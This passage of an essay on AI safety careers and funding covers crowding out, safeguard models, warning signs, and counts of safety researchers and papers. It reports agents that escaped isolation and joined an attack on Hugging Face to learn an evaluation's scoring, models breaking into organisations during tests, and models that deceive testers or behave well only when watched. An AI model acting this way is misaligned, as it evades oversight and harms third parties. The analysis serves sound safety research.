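Others thought this undervalued DeepMind. One pointed out that useful alignment research helps everyone once it is published, wherever its authors work. Another noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had supported an international AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, while Anthropic had said very little about international coordination. But Google ultimately controls DeepMind, so it was unclear how much Hassabis's opinion would count.

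### O-rings and Swiss cheese

According to one reply, the answer depends on whether safety at a developer is more like an O-ring or like Swiss cheese. An O-ring is the kind of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If safety is like an O-ring, every part of the system has to work. If it is like Swiss cheese, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

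The reply ended there, but a small example shows what each picture implies about the next hire. Suppose a strong developer and a weak one each have three safeguards, all of which fail independently. Two of the safeguards work 90% of the time at the strong developer and 50% of the time at the weak one. The third works 50% of the time at both, and a new researcher can raise that to 90% at whichever developer she joins.

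| Chance that the developer avoids disaster | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| O-ring: all three safeguards must work | 40.5% → 72.9% | 12.5% → 22.5% |
| Swiss cheese: one working safeguard is enough | 99.5% → 99.9% | 87.5% → 97.5% |

Under the O-ring model of safety, she adds more than three times as much at the strong developer, because good work on one safeguard is wasted when the others fail. She adds 25 times as much at the weak developer if the Swiss cheese model is right, because the strong one hardly needs another layer. The commenter added that people who favour the O-ring model might be less keen on working at any developer. A possible reason is that, in the table, the weak developer still has a 77.5% chance of disaster even after an excellent hire.

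The O-ring argument for joining the strong developer also depends on one safe developer being enough. If a disaster at either developer would harm everyone, both must avoid one. Under the O-ring picture, the chance that both do rises from about 5% to 9% whichever developer she joins. Under the Swiss-cheese picture, it rises from 87% to 97% if she joins the weak developer and barely changes if she joins the strong one. So when every developer has to be safe, joining the strong one is not the better choice under either picture. Concentrating researchers there then needs another justification, such as better research that the weak developer can copy.

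Real safeguards may not fail independently. A model that can deceive its testers might also deceive the people who monitor it after release, and an extra safeguard would then help less than it does in the table.

### Which premises have lasted since 2024

Anthropic still relies on other companies' computers, but it no longer has one obvious supplier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that the company's share prospectus disclosed $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, including large contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Alphabet. If one of these suppliers stopped renting to Anthropic, the others could make up at least some of the loss. But Alphabet is already a direct rival, because it owns Google DeepMind.

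Anthropic is also no longer small. It had more than five times as many employees in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so a new recruit is a much smaller part of it. But a researcher's influence also depends on who makes the decisions. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. A safety researcher among several thousand employees may therefore still be able to change a great deal, but perhaps only if they have the founders' attention.

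DeepMind's advantage in talent looks weaker. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the architecture behind modern language models, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after his move was announced, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Neither was a safety researcher, but their departures matter to Xu's case, which rested on DeepMind's ability to build the smartest models. Carlini's account also weakens the reply that research is valuable wherever people do it, since researchers elsewhere cannot use a paper that DeepMind does not approve for publication.

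The evidence about Anthropic's safety culture is mixed. In February 2026, the company dropped one of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Wiblin criticised the company in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for quietly circulating a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training. In late November, however, Amodei delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks, which he called substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. A government institute could not add safety staff this way because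 it has no capability researchers to reassign.

The commenter who believed in a threshold said in 2024 that, to show it had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to explain publicly why the risk of extinction is hard to deal with, and plan to campaign, in at least some circumstances, for a worldwide shutdown of twenty years or more. Anthropic remains below the threshold by this demanding standard. Amodei's November essay argued for slowing down but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

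### Leaving, and reasons to stay

Some people think safety-minded staff should not work at developers at all. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate, though not fake, given the competitive pressure they were under. He thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

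Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted him as saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

Some of those who stayed agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. They disagree with Coxon mainly about what a person who believes this should do.

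Carlsmith gave one of the fullest arguments for working at a leading AI company. He did so even though he thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He argued that a leading developer can study its own advanced models, publish what it learns and set an example for the industry, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do so. He was wary of relying on it to do these things if they would cripple its business. He also argued that one person's work there could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good overall. A critic replied that he could instead have worked for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat.

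An older exchange, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, offers a more modest reason to stay. Even a researcher with a ceremonial role would learn what was happening inside a leading company. That knowledge helps outsiders only if she can share it. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure might still affect what he wrote.

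Equity raises the financial cost of both speaking out and leaving. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. In June 2026, holders could not yet exercise about half of Anthropic's outstanding options, measured by value. A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that holding shares can help an employee who favors a costly precaution, because she can tell colleagues that she will lose money too. Outsiders, however, are more likely to trust someone with nothing to gain.

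The effect of leaving also depends on the job. Coxon did capability research, so his departure took labour away from the race, whereas a safety researcher's departure may free resources for it. Where people go next matters too. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, proposed that Anthropic's worried staff quit and found a safer AI company, which is what former OpenAI employees with similar worries did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

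One resignation rarely stops a project, but a joint departure might. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried about AI. If that is true across the industry, a joint departure of everyone who is seriously worried would take away many of the developers' most experienced people. Each of them could reasonably stay while the others stay and leave if the others leave, which makes this a coordination problem like the electrician's contract. The danger is that only some would leave, and the least worried people would remain in charge.

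Staff may have some of this effect without leaving. Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys". A threat to resign works only if managers believe it, so Coxon's departure may have led managers to take the objections of people who stayed more seriously.

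## Whether added safety work replaces work companies would have done

When a safety researcher resigns from a developer, the company can often hire someone else to do her job. Companies might also do the research that foundations and governments pay for if no one else funded it. A developer that can read about a safety method in a published paper has less reason to pay its own staff to invent one, so outside money might not increase the total amount of safety research. Economists call it crowding out when one party contributes less because another contributes more.

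*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, applies the idea to AI companies. It starts from much the same premise as Askell and colleagues, that a company spends on safety only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If so, anyone who does safety research that companies want anyway, whether inside or outside a company, has almost no effect on how much of it gets done.

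A safety researcher could even do slight harm. If a company would have had to pay more for someone equally good who didn't care about the cause, hiring her leaves it more money to spend on the AI race. If she works outside and publishes, every company that uses her results saves money. The author doubts that this matters much, because safety budgets are small, and adds that saving a company money would be good if the company mostly cared about humanity and acted sensibly.

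### Fifty researchers from outside

In the earlier example, each of the five developers gained 100 ln(*S*) from a total of *S* safety researchers and paid 1 for each one it hired, and they stopped hiring when the total reached 100. Suppose a foundation now pays for 50 more, who do the same kind of work and publish it. If the developers kept all their own researchers, the total would be 150 and the last one would be worth only 0.67 to her employer. The developers therefore cut 50 of their own, which brings the total back to 100 and the value of the last one back to 1.

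| Outside researchers | Developers' researchers | Total | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 150 | 50 |

If the foundation pays for 50 outside researchers, the developers save the cost of 50 of their own, and the total number of researchers does not change. Once the foundation pays for more than 100, the developers have nobody left to cut, and each further researcher adds to the total.

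A foundation that tried a small grant first would see no effect and might give up, although a large grant would have worked. Two foundations that can each afford 75 researchers have a coordination problem, because either one alone would add nothing, but together they would add 50. If the benefit to everyone, including people outside the industry, is 2,000 ln(*S*), as in the earlier example, a large grant that raises the total from 100 to 150 is worth about 811. This easily justifies paying for all 150 researchers, even though 100 of them only replace people the developers would have hired.

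Outside researchers can replace only the work that companies would otherwise do. In the race version of the example, the developers employed just 50 safety researchers, so 100 from outside would raise the total by 50. If a tighter race led them to employ only 10, then 50 from outside would raise the total by 40. Crowding out is therefore least worrying for the work that companies neglect most.

### The neutrality theorem

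The theory of crowding out comes from work on private giving. Suppose two donors have 90 each, which they can spend on themselves or give to a public good. Each tries to maximise her own spending multiplied by their combined giving. Each then gives 30 and keeps 60, so the public good receives 60.

If 20 moves from the first donor to the second, they have 70 and 110. The first now gives 10 and the second gives 50. Both still keep 60, and the public good still receives 60.

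Warr (1983), in *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution*, proved that when people pay voluntarily for a single public good, moving income among them does not change the total amount provided, even if they have very different preferences. The result requires that everyone whose income changes is already contributing and that nobody loses more than she was giving. The proof uses the fact that, at given prices, the amount each person keeps for herself depends only on the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budget then gives an equation for that total that depends on their combined income but not on how it is divided.

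*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended the result by showing that a large enough transfer does change the total, because it changes who contributes. If the first donor loses 40 instead of 20, she stops giving. The second donor then has 130 and gives 65, so the total rises by 5.

Taxes have a similar effect. If a government takes 10 from each of the two original donors and spends the 20 on the public good, each donor cuts her own gift from 30 to 20 and the total stays at 60. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, found the same dollar-for-dollar response to government transfers that serve the same purpose as private charity. Such transfers change nothing until they have reduced private giving to zero, which is why only the largest grant in the table had any effect.

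But a foundation's money comes from outside the developers' budgets. If an outsider gives 30 to the donors' public good, the donors cut their combined gifts from 60 to 40, and the total rises to 70. It rises because the grant leaves the donors better off, and they spend part of the gain on the public good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theorem and its extensions, likewise note that moving income from someone who gives nothing to someone who gives raises the total in the basic model.

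The five developers cut back by the full 50 because the example assumes that having more money does not make them value safety research more. That assumption is reasonable for a company that only wants profit, since it puts each dollar wherever it earns most. A company whose owners care about safety for its own sake might spend some of the savings on safety research.

The theorem also assumes that contributors ignore their own effect on prices, and *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it can fail when they don't. Large developers might consider this effect, because their hiring pushes up the salaries of scarce researchers. Suppose the salary is proportional to the total number of researchers employed and equals 1 when there are 100. Each developer then hires slightly fewer to keep salaries down, and the total is about 91. With 50 outside researchers, each developer has a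 smaller payroll and gains less from keeping salaries down, so it holds back less and the total rises to about 96. The 50 outside researchers therefore add only about 5 to the total, so most of the crowding out remains.

### When outside work is not a substitute

Donors may also value the act of giving. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) describes people who get a "warm glow" from their own gifts as well as benefiting from the public good. Other people's gifts don't provide that glow, so when others give more, these donors reduce their own gifts by less than the increase.

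A developer has a similar reason to keep its own safety team, which knows the company's models and may help it recruit. Suppose each of the five developers gains an extra 20 ln(*s*) from employing *s* safety researchers. Each then hires 40, for a total of 200. When a foundation pays for 50 more, each developer cuts its team to about 36, and the total rises to 228. More than half of the foundation's researchers now add to the total instead of replacing company hires.

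Companies also cannot cut work that they were never doing. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical safety research probably would not happen otherwise, so it adds to the total. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* similarly favours both ambitious approaches to alignment and research on how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

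Funding safety work that companies don't pay for can still reduce the work they do pay for if another funder supports both kinds. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya in which contributors to different public goods affect each other through someone who contributes to both. For example, suppose companies pay only for evaluations, while a foundation pays for both evaluations and theory. If a government starts to fund theory, the foundation may move money from theory to evaluations, and the companies may then do fewer evaluations.

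The work companies would do anyway also changes over time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a shift in safety research from universities to AI companies and well-funded non-profits. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that funders have lost little to crowding out so far, because until recently companies had little commercial incentive to work on the risk of human extinction. That incentive is now stronger, so a grant for something a company might produce a few months later does much less good.

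Two researchers can also do the same job differently. One argument for having people who care about catastrophic risk work on safety inside companies is that others might aim for whatever improves safety scores. A model could then learn to hide a problem that remains. Replacing someone who cares about catastrophic risk with someone less careful would make the model more dangerous, even with the same number of safety researchers.

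### How much crowding out economists have measured

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, had students play a game in groups of three. Each player had seven tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund. The group did best if everyone put in six, but in equilibrium each would put in three. In some groups, two of each player's tokens went into the fund automatically, like a tax. If crowding out were complete, taxed players would add only one token each, and the total would still be three per player.

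The two-token tax raised average contributions by 0.57 tokens, so players cut their voluntary contributions by 71.5% of the tax. The students changed partners every four rounds. In the last round with each set of partners, when they had no future rounds together to consider, the cut was 84% of the tax. Another laboratory experiment, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, tested Warr's theorem directly by moving income between players without warning. The total they gave did not change, as the theorem predicts, but individual players adjusted their gifts by less than it predicts.

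Estimates from real charities are much lower. Andreoni cites three studies in which government grants reduced private donations by 5%, about 13% (for public radio) and about 28% of the amount granted. If developers responded like the donors in these studies, 50 outside researchers would add between 36 and 47 to the total, compared with about 14 if developers responded like the students.

Companies could be more responsive than either group, because a developer's staff read the research that outsiders publish and its managers have to justify their budgets, whereas donors may not notice a government grant. But an outside paper cannot replace a company's work on its own unreleased model. The first difference would make crowding out larger than in charity, and the second would make it smaller. The figures from charity therefore show that complete crowding out is far from inevitable, but they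 are a poor guide to its size in AI safety.

### Fewer warning signs

The second argument in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* would apply even if companies never cut their research in response to outside work. Visible accidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work or stricter rules. Accidents then become rarer, the alarm fades, and the effort falls again. The author compares this to a slow and jerky thermostat. This cycle keeps safety at a level that seems adequate given the warning signs people see, which may be well below what is actually adequate.

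Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry with *S* safety researchers has 200/*S* serious incidents a year. Developers hire safety researchers when there are more than two incidents a year and cut them when there are fewer, so they settle at 100 researchers. Someone then gives them a filter that halves the number of incidents. With only one incident a year, developers cut researchers until 50 remain and there are two incidents a year again. Now suppose there is also a hidden danger, such as models that behave well only while people are watching. The filter doesn't reduce this danger, but doubling the number of researchers halves it. After the cuts, the hidden danger is twice as large as before, though the public sees the same number of incidents.

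The author divides the future into three phases to work out when this matters. In the first, AI systems cannot take over the world even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could, but companies prevent it with AI control, which means measures that limit the damage a system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. In the third, control no longer works, and people are safe only if the systems have good goals or accept correction. Warning signs are most useful in the first phase, when they might persuade governments to agree to a treaty and no accident can yet kill everyone.

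The author concludes that companies should develop control methods but perhaps not use them yet. Safety work that prevents warnings in the first phase may even be slightly harmful. The harm is only slight because companies that let small incidents happen would probably respond with work that prevents larger ones anyway.

This is risky advice. Nobody can be sure when the first phase ends, and the author admits not knowing how long it takes to put control measures in place. A company would lose some warnings by adopting them too early, but it could lose control of its systems if it waits too long. Incidents in the first phase can also hurt people who never agreed to take the risk. And the argument would count against fixing almost any visible fault, so it needs strong evidence that the remaining faults would otherwise be fatal and that governments would respond well to more accidents.

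Companies might not respond to warnings of danger at all. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing companies that each receive private evidence of danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence, but its rival may suspect it of exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage. Both can then require too much evidence before acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. This problem may be less severe for public accidents, because outsiders can investigate them and companies can't as easily dismiss them as a rival's trick.

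Evaluations seem a better way to produce warnings, since a test can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. The writer who proposed the equilibrium argument mostly agrees but worries that early tests would also help companies fix problems before a more striking incident occurs.

The author recommends that funders support campaigns for AI policy and research on verifying a treaty. Companies could respond to the campaigns by spending more on lobbying, which would cancel some of the benefit. The author expects campaigners to make progress anyway, because people distrust technology companies and because a group with a plan ready could have a lot of influence after a serious incident.

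### What companies did after the Hugging Face incident

Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026) uses a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as its main example of a warning sign. The article says the attack happened while OpenAI researchers were evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of two models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks on their own, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

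OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The staff transfers to alignment, security and monitoring that Mathur reported in November were in addition to these measures.

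Companies give up a lot when they make pauses and transfers on this scale, so these moves are reasonable evidence that companies respond when danger becomes visible. They are weaker evidence that the Hugging Face attack caused each response. Anthropic had its own breaches to deal with, and by November its models were more capable and its leaders were publicly calling for a slower pace. Anthropic might have moved the staff even without the Hugging Face attack.

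Crowding out also requires companies to cut safety work when outsiders do more of it or when accidents become rare. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 tests this. Companies may increase their safety staff after a scare and then keep them, because the new teams find more problems and managers don't want to explain a cut. If so, preventing incidents would slow the growth of safety teams without shrinking them. A better test would be whether a developer reduces its own evaluation team after an outside body such as METR takes over some of its tests.

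The responses also favoured work on the kind of accident that had just happened. Better monitoring can catch agents that break out of a test, but it may do little about a model that hides its intentions for months. An incident that companies have contained gives them no obvious reason to fund theoretical research on that problem.

### Two ways to count a contribution

People who want to know how much good they do usually look at their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they act and what would happen if they didn't. Adding up these impacts can give strange totals when several people contribute to the same result.

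Suppose two researchers are both needed for a result worth 100. Each has a counterfactual impact of 100, because there would be no result without them both. Those impacts add up to 200, twice what the result is worth. If either researcher could have achieved the result alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have done it anyway. The impacts then add up to zero, even though the result is still worth 100.

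The Shapley value divides the result among the researchers so that their shares always add up to the total. Each researcher's share is the average of what they add when the researchers join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If both researchers are needed, the second to join adds the full 100, and if either is enough, the first does. Each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each has a value of 50 in both cases.

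| | Both researchers needed | Either researcher enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

Counterfactual impact is the right measure for a researcher who knows what the others will do. If either of two researchers could solve a problem alone and one is already working on it, the other should do something else. A Shapley value of 50 might persuade her to spend 30 on joining, which would be wasted because her work would add nothing.

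The Shapley value measures how much credit each person deserves and prevents a group from counting the same result twice. Suppose a result worth 100 needs two researchers, who would cost 60 each. If two funders each claim an impact of 100, both will pay, and together they will spend 120, more than the result is worth. If each instead uses the Shapley value of 50, both will correctly refuse. But if one funder has already paid and cannot get the money back, the other should pay too, because spending 60 more now secures the full 100.

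In the five-developer example, a foundation that pays for 50 of the 100 researchers can truthfully claim that its people do half of the work. That figure might help a board share out credit, but to decide whether to renew the grant, the board needs to know that the developers would hire 50 more people if the foundation stopped paying.

### Replaceability in careers

Effective altruists have long debated how replaceability should affect career choice. In the simplest version of the argument, someone who takes a job adds only the difference between the good she would do and the good the next-best candidate would do. If she would do 12 units of good at a safety organisation and the runner-up would do 10, her impact is 2 units.

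This assumes that the runner-up does nothing useful elsewhere. Suppose she instead takes a safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty and does 9 units of good there. The first researcher's impact is then the 12 units she does herself, minus the 10 the runner-up would have done in her place, plus the 9 the runner-up does elsewhere, for a total of 11. This is almost as large as the 12 units it would be if nobody could have replaced the first researcher.

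Replaceability therefore matters most where there are many good candidates and few places. Research fellowships turn away nearly all their applicants, so they can probably replace most of their fellows with people nearly as good. MATS found senior researchers to be in short supply, so a post that one of them turns down may stay empty. Replaceability also depends on the job. A developer that needs someone to stop its chatbot from giving offensive answers will keep looking until it finds one, but it may not create a post in a neglected area of theory unless a particular researcher asks for it.

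*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* accepts counterfactual reasoning but argues that people often apply it too narrowly. A researcher who assumes that everyone else will carry on as before may overestimate what she adds, because a company could cut a position if she does the same work and publishes it for free. If she assumes that companies will always fill the gap, she may skip work that nobody else would do. She can estimate her impact better by asking whether the company has a budget for the work and whether anyone else has applied to do it.

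## What counts of people and papers show

Some disagreements about how safety research is allocated are partly factual. Wentworth thinks most researchers work on easy problems, and Xu thought too many had chosen Anthropic over Google DeepMind. The free-riding argument applies fully only to research that companies publish. It would therefore help to know how many safety researchers there are, how they are divided between agendas and employers, and how much of their work is published. There are rough figures for the first two, but very little on the third.

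### How many people there are

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety. He later gave a 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in a reply to *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, an online discussion of the earlier figure. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. About 600 of the 1,100 were in technical research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

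McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He guessed how many people at each one worked on safety from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. His technical list had 70 organisations, and the 67 still active in 2025 had 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). On the curve that best fitted his data, technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, which would double their number in a little over three and a half years. Non-technical FTEs grew by about 30% a year.

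These growth rates depend on McAleese's assumption that each organisation had as many staff in every year since its founding as it had in 2025. His data therefore show DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. For 2015 the method gave about 50 FTEs, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

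Comparing his two counts directly gives higher growth rates. Technical FTEs rose from about 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical FTEs from about 100 to 500, or 71% a year. These rates are probably too high, because he searched more thoroughly the second time and found organisations he had missed in 2022.

Capability research may be growing even faster. Another reader pointed out that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years, and guessed that capability research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year and safety research by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher will fall by about 42% in five years.

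### Who the count leaves out

An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and so had missed the many university researchers who work on safety without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed. His figures would leave out, for example, someone who spends half her time on new alignment methods and half on ordinary tests of language models. He also suspected that safety research had grown faster at universities than at new organisations linked to effective altruism, so the true total could be much higher.

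The same critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. An early version of the technical list included only one Chinese research group, with ten people.

Some of the errors are overcounts. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there replied that perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI.

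McAleese probably missed more people than he counted by mistake. One reader noticed that his estimates for past years rose with each update, because he kept finding groups he had missed. The reader calculated that if the latest count misses as many people as the earlier ones did, the true figure is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of 600.

Even an exact total would not show whether the field is too small. A reader compared the field with Britain's 690,900 green jobs in 2023. McAleese replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, whereas Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

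### How many work at developers

In the early version of McAleese's list, Anthropic had 40 technical FTEs, DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. That is 90 in total, or about 15% of the field, so on these figures most safety researchers do not work at the leading AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any developer.

But the figures for developers are the least reliable in the list. McAleese estimated them from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability. A reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. If so, it was at least as large as Anthropic's in this count, and the difference Xu worried about had disappeared by 2025.

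Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) suggests that AI developers employ a much larger share of technical safety researchers. It estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour during or after training. Most are on the teams at AI companies that turn newly trained models into products. If all 500 work at developers and McAleese counted none of them, developers would employ 590 of about 1,100 technical safety researchers, or 53%.

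The share of safety researchers who work at developers could be 15% or more than half, depending on whether training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as safety research. Customers pay for this type of work. Someone who worries about catastrophic risks may reasonably leave most of it out, but should then also leave it out when judging how much safety research companies do.

In both estimates, safety staff are a small part of each company. Across the five developers Arb Research compares, safety teams range from less than 1% of all staff at one to less than 5% at another. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate in March and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred people.

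Counts of company staff also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 people to alignment, security and monitoring, more than McAleese had counted across all four developers a year earlier. Not all of those Anthropic moved will do research, but a count from 2025 is a poor guide to where safety staff work now.

### How they are spread across agendas

McAleese's largest categories were miscellaneous, mostly experimental work, language model safety, and interpretability. But he put each organisation in only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams working on control, evaluation and several other problems.

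The *Shallow review* classifies research by agenda instead, so one organisation can appear under many headings. It covers about 70 agendas over the year to the end of November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected more than 3,000 links from research archives, forums and newsletters, used language models to help filter and sort them, then checked the results by hand. The table shows some of its estimates and the number of papers and posts it lists for each agenda.

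| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 100 or more | 57 |
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more | 34 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | 100 or more | 6 |
| Reverse-engineering how models work | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (breaking a model's internal activity into concepts) | 50–100 | 44 |
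| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds and AI systems form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 |

Neither the review nor its methods page explains how the team arrived at the FTE figures. The writers relied on public information, spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of what they cover. The upper estimate for AI control is ten times the lower one. Adding up the figures does not give the size of the field, because the same person can appear under several agendas. Even without iterative alignment, the lower estimates sum to more than 1,100, nearly twice McAleese's technical total.

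But some differences are too large for these problems to explain. The review gives estimates for eight theoretical agendas, including Wentworth's own, natural abstractions. The upper estimates add up to 73 people, or fewer if some people work on more than one agenda. Red-teaming and testing what models can do each have at least 100. The review has no estimate for agent foundations, but McAleese's list has only eight people at active organisations in that category, so adding them would keep the theoretical total below 100.

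The review probably misses some theorists because it relies on papers and blog posts and, by its own account, mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Someone who has spent two years on a hard problem without publishing would not appear in it. Wentworth thinks the field needs this kind of researcher, so the review may undercount the group he cares about most. There would have to be dozens of them for theory to match either of the two largest kinds of testing.

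Counting papers can make a large research agenda look neglected. The review lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding but only 6 on safeguards, which is one of the largest agendas and has at least as many researchers as sparse coding. Safeguards researchers may publish few papers because companies build safeguards into products, or because describing a filter in detail would help people get around it.

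The review also contained errors. Someone from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the entry on its work gave three invented paper titles, apparently written by a language model, though the links led to real papers. The entry now has the right titles. The review lists about 800 links, up from about 300 a year earlier, but its writers attribute part of the increase to a more thorough search. They say the field is growing by around 20% a year but give no source, so their figure may not be independent of McAleese's.

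### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A language model helped identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and factual errors as well as alignment. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

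After this adjustment, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. This difference may not count against the theory that companies neglect safety research, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a company writes 12 safety papers in every 100, the same as the universities, and holds back 25 of the other 88 to keep them from its rivals. Safety papers then make up 12 of the 75 it publishes, or 16%.

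The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing models, usually before release. Universities paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks and uses. The last column below shows the number of university papers per company paper.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
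|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies wrote relatively little about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. They wrote relatively more about false statements and faulty code, which customers notice and dislike. One would expect this if companies favour safety work that helps sell their products. But the numbers are small, and there are other explanations. Universities have medical and business schools, whose staff write about medicine and finance. A keyword search also finds papers unrelated to safety, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research.

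The sample also leaves out non-profits, government institutes and every university outside the United States. It excludes system cards, the documents that companies publish about the testing of new models. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards now contain much of its public safety work, so the study probably underestimates how much safety research OpenAI shares.

### How much of the work is shared

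The study found fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023 across much of its sample, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, which fits Carlini's account of why he left. They also note that DeepMind has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models, so its staff may simply be writing fewer papers. The figures cover all generative AI research, so safety papers may not have followed the same trend.

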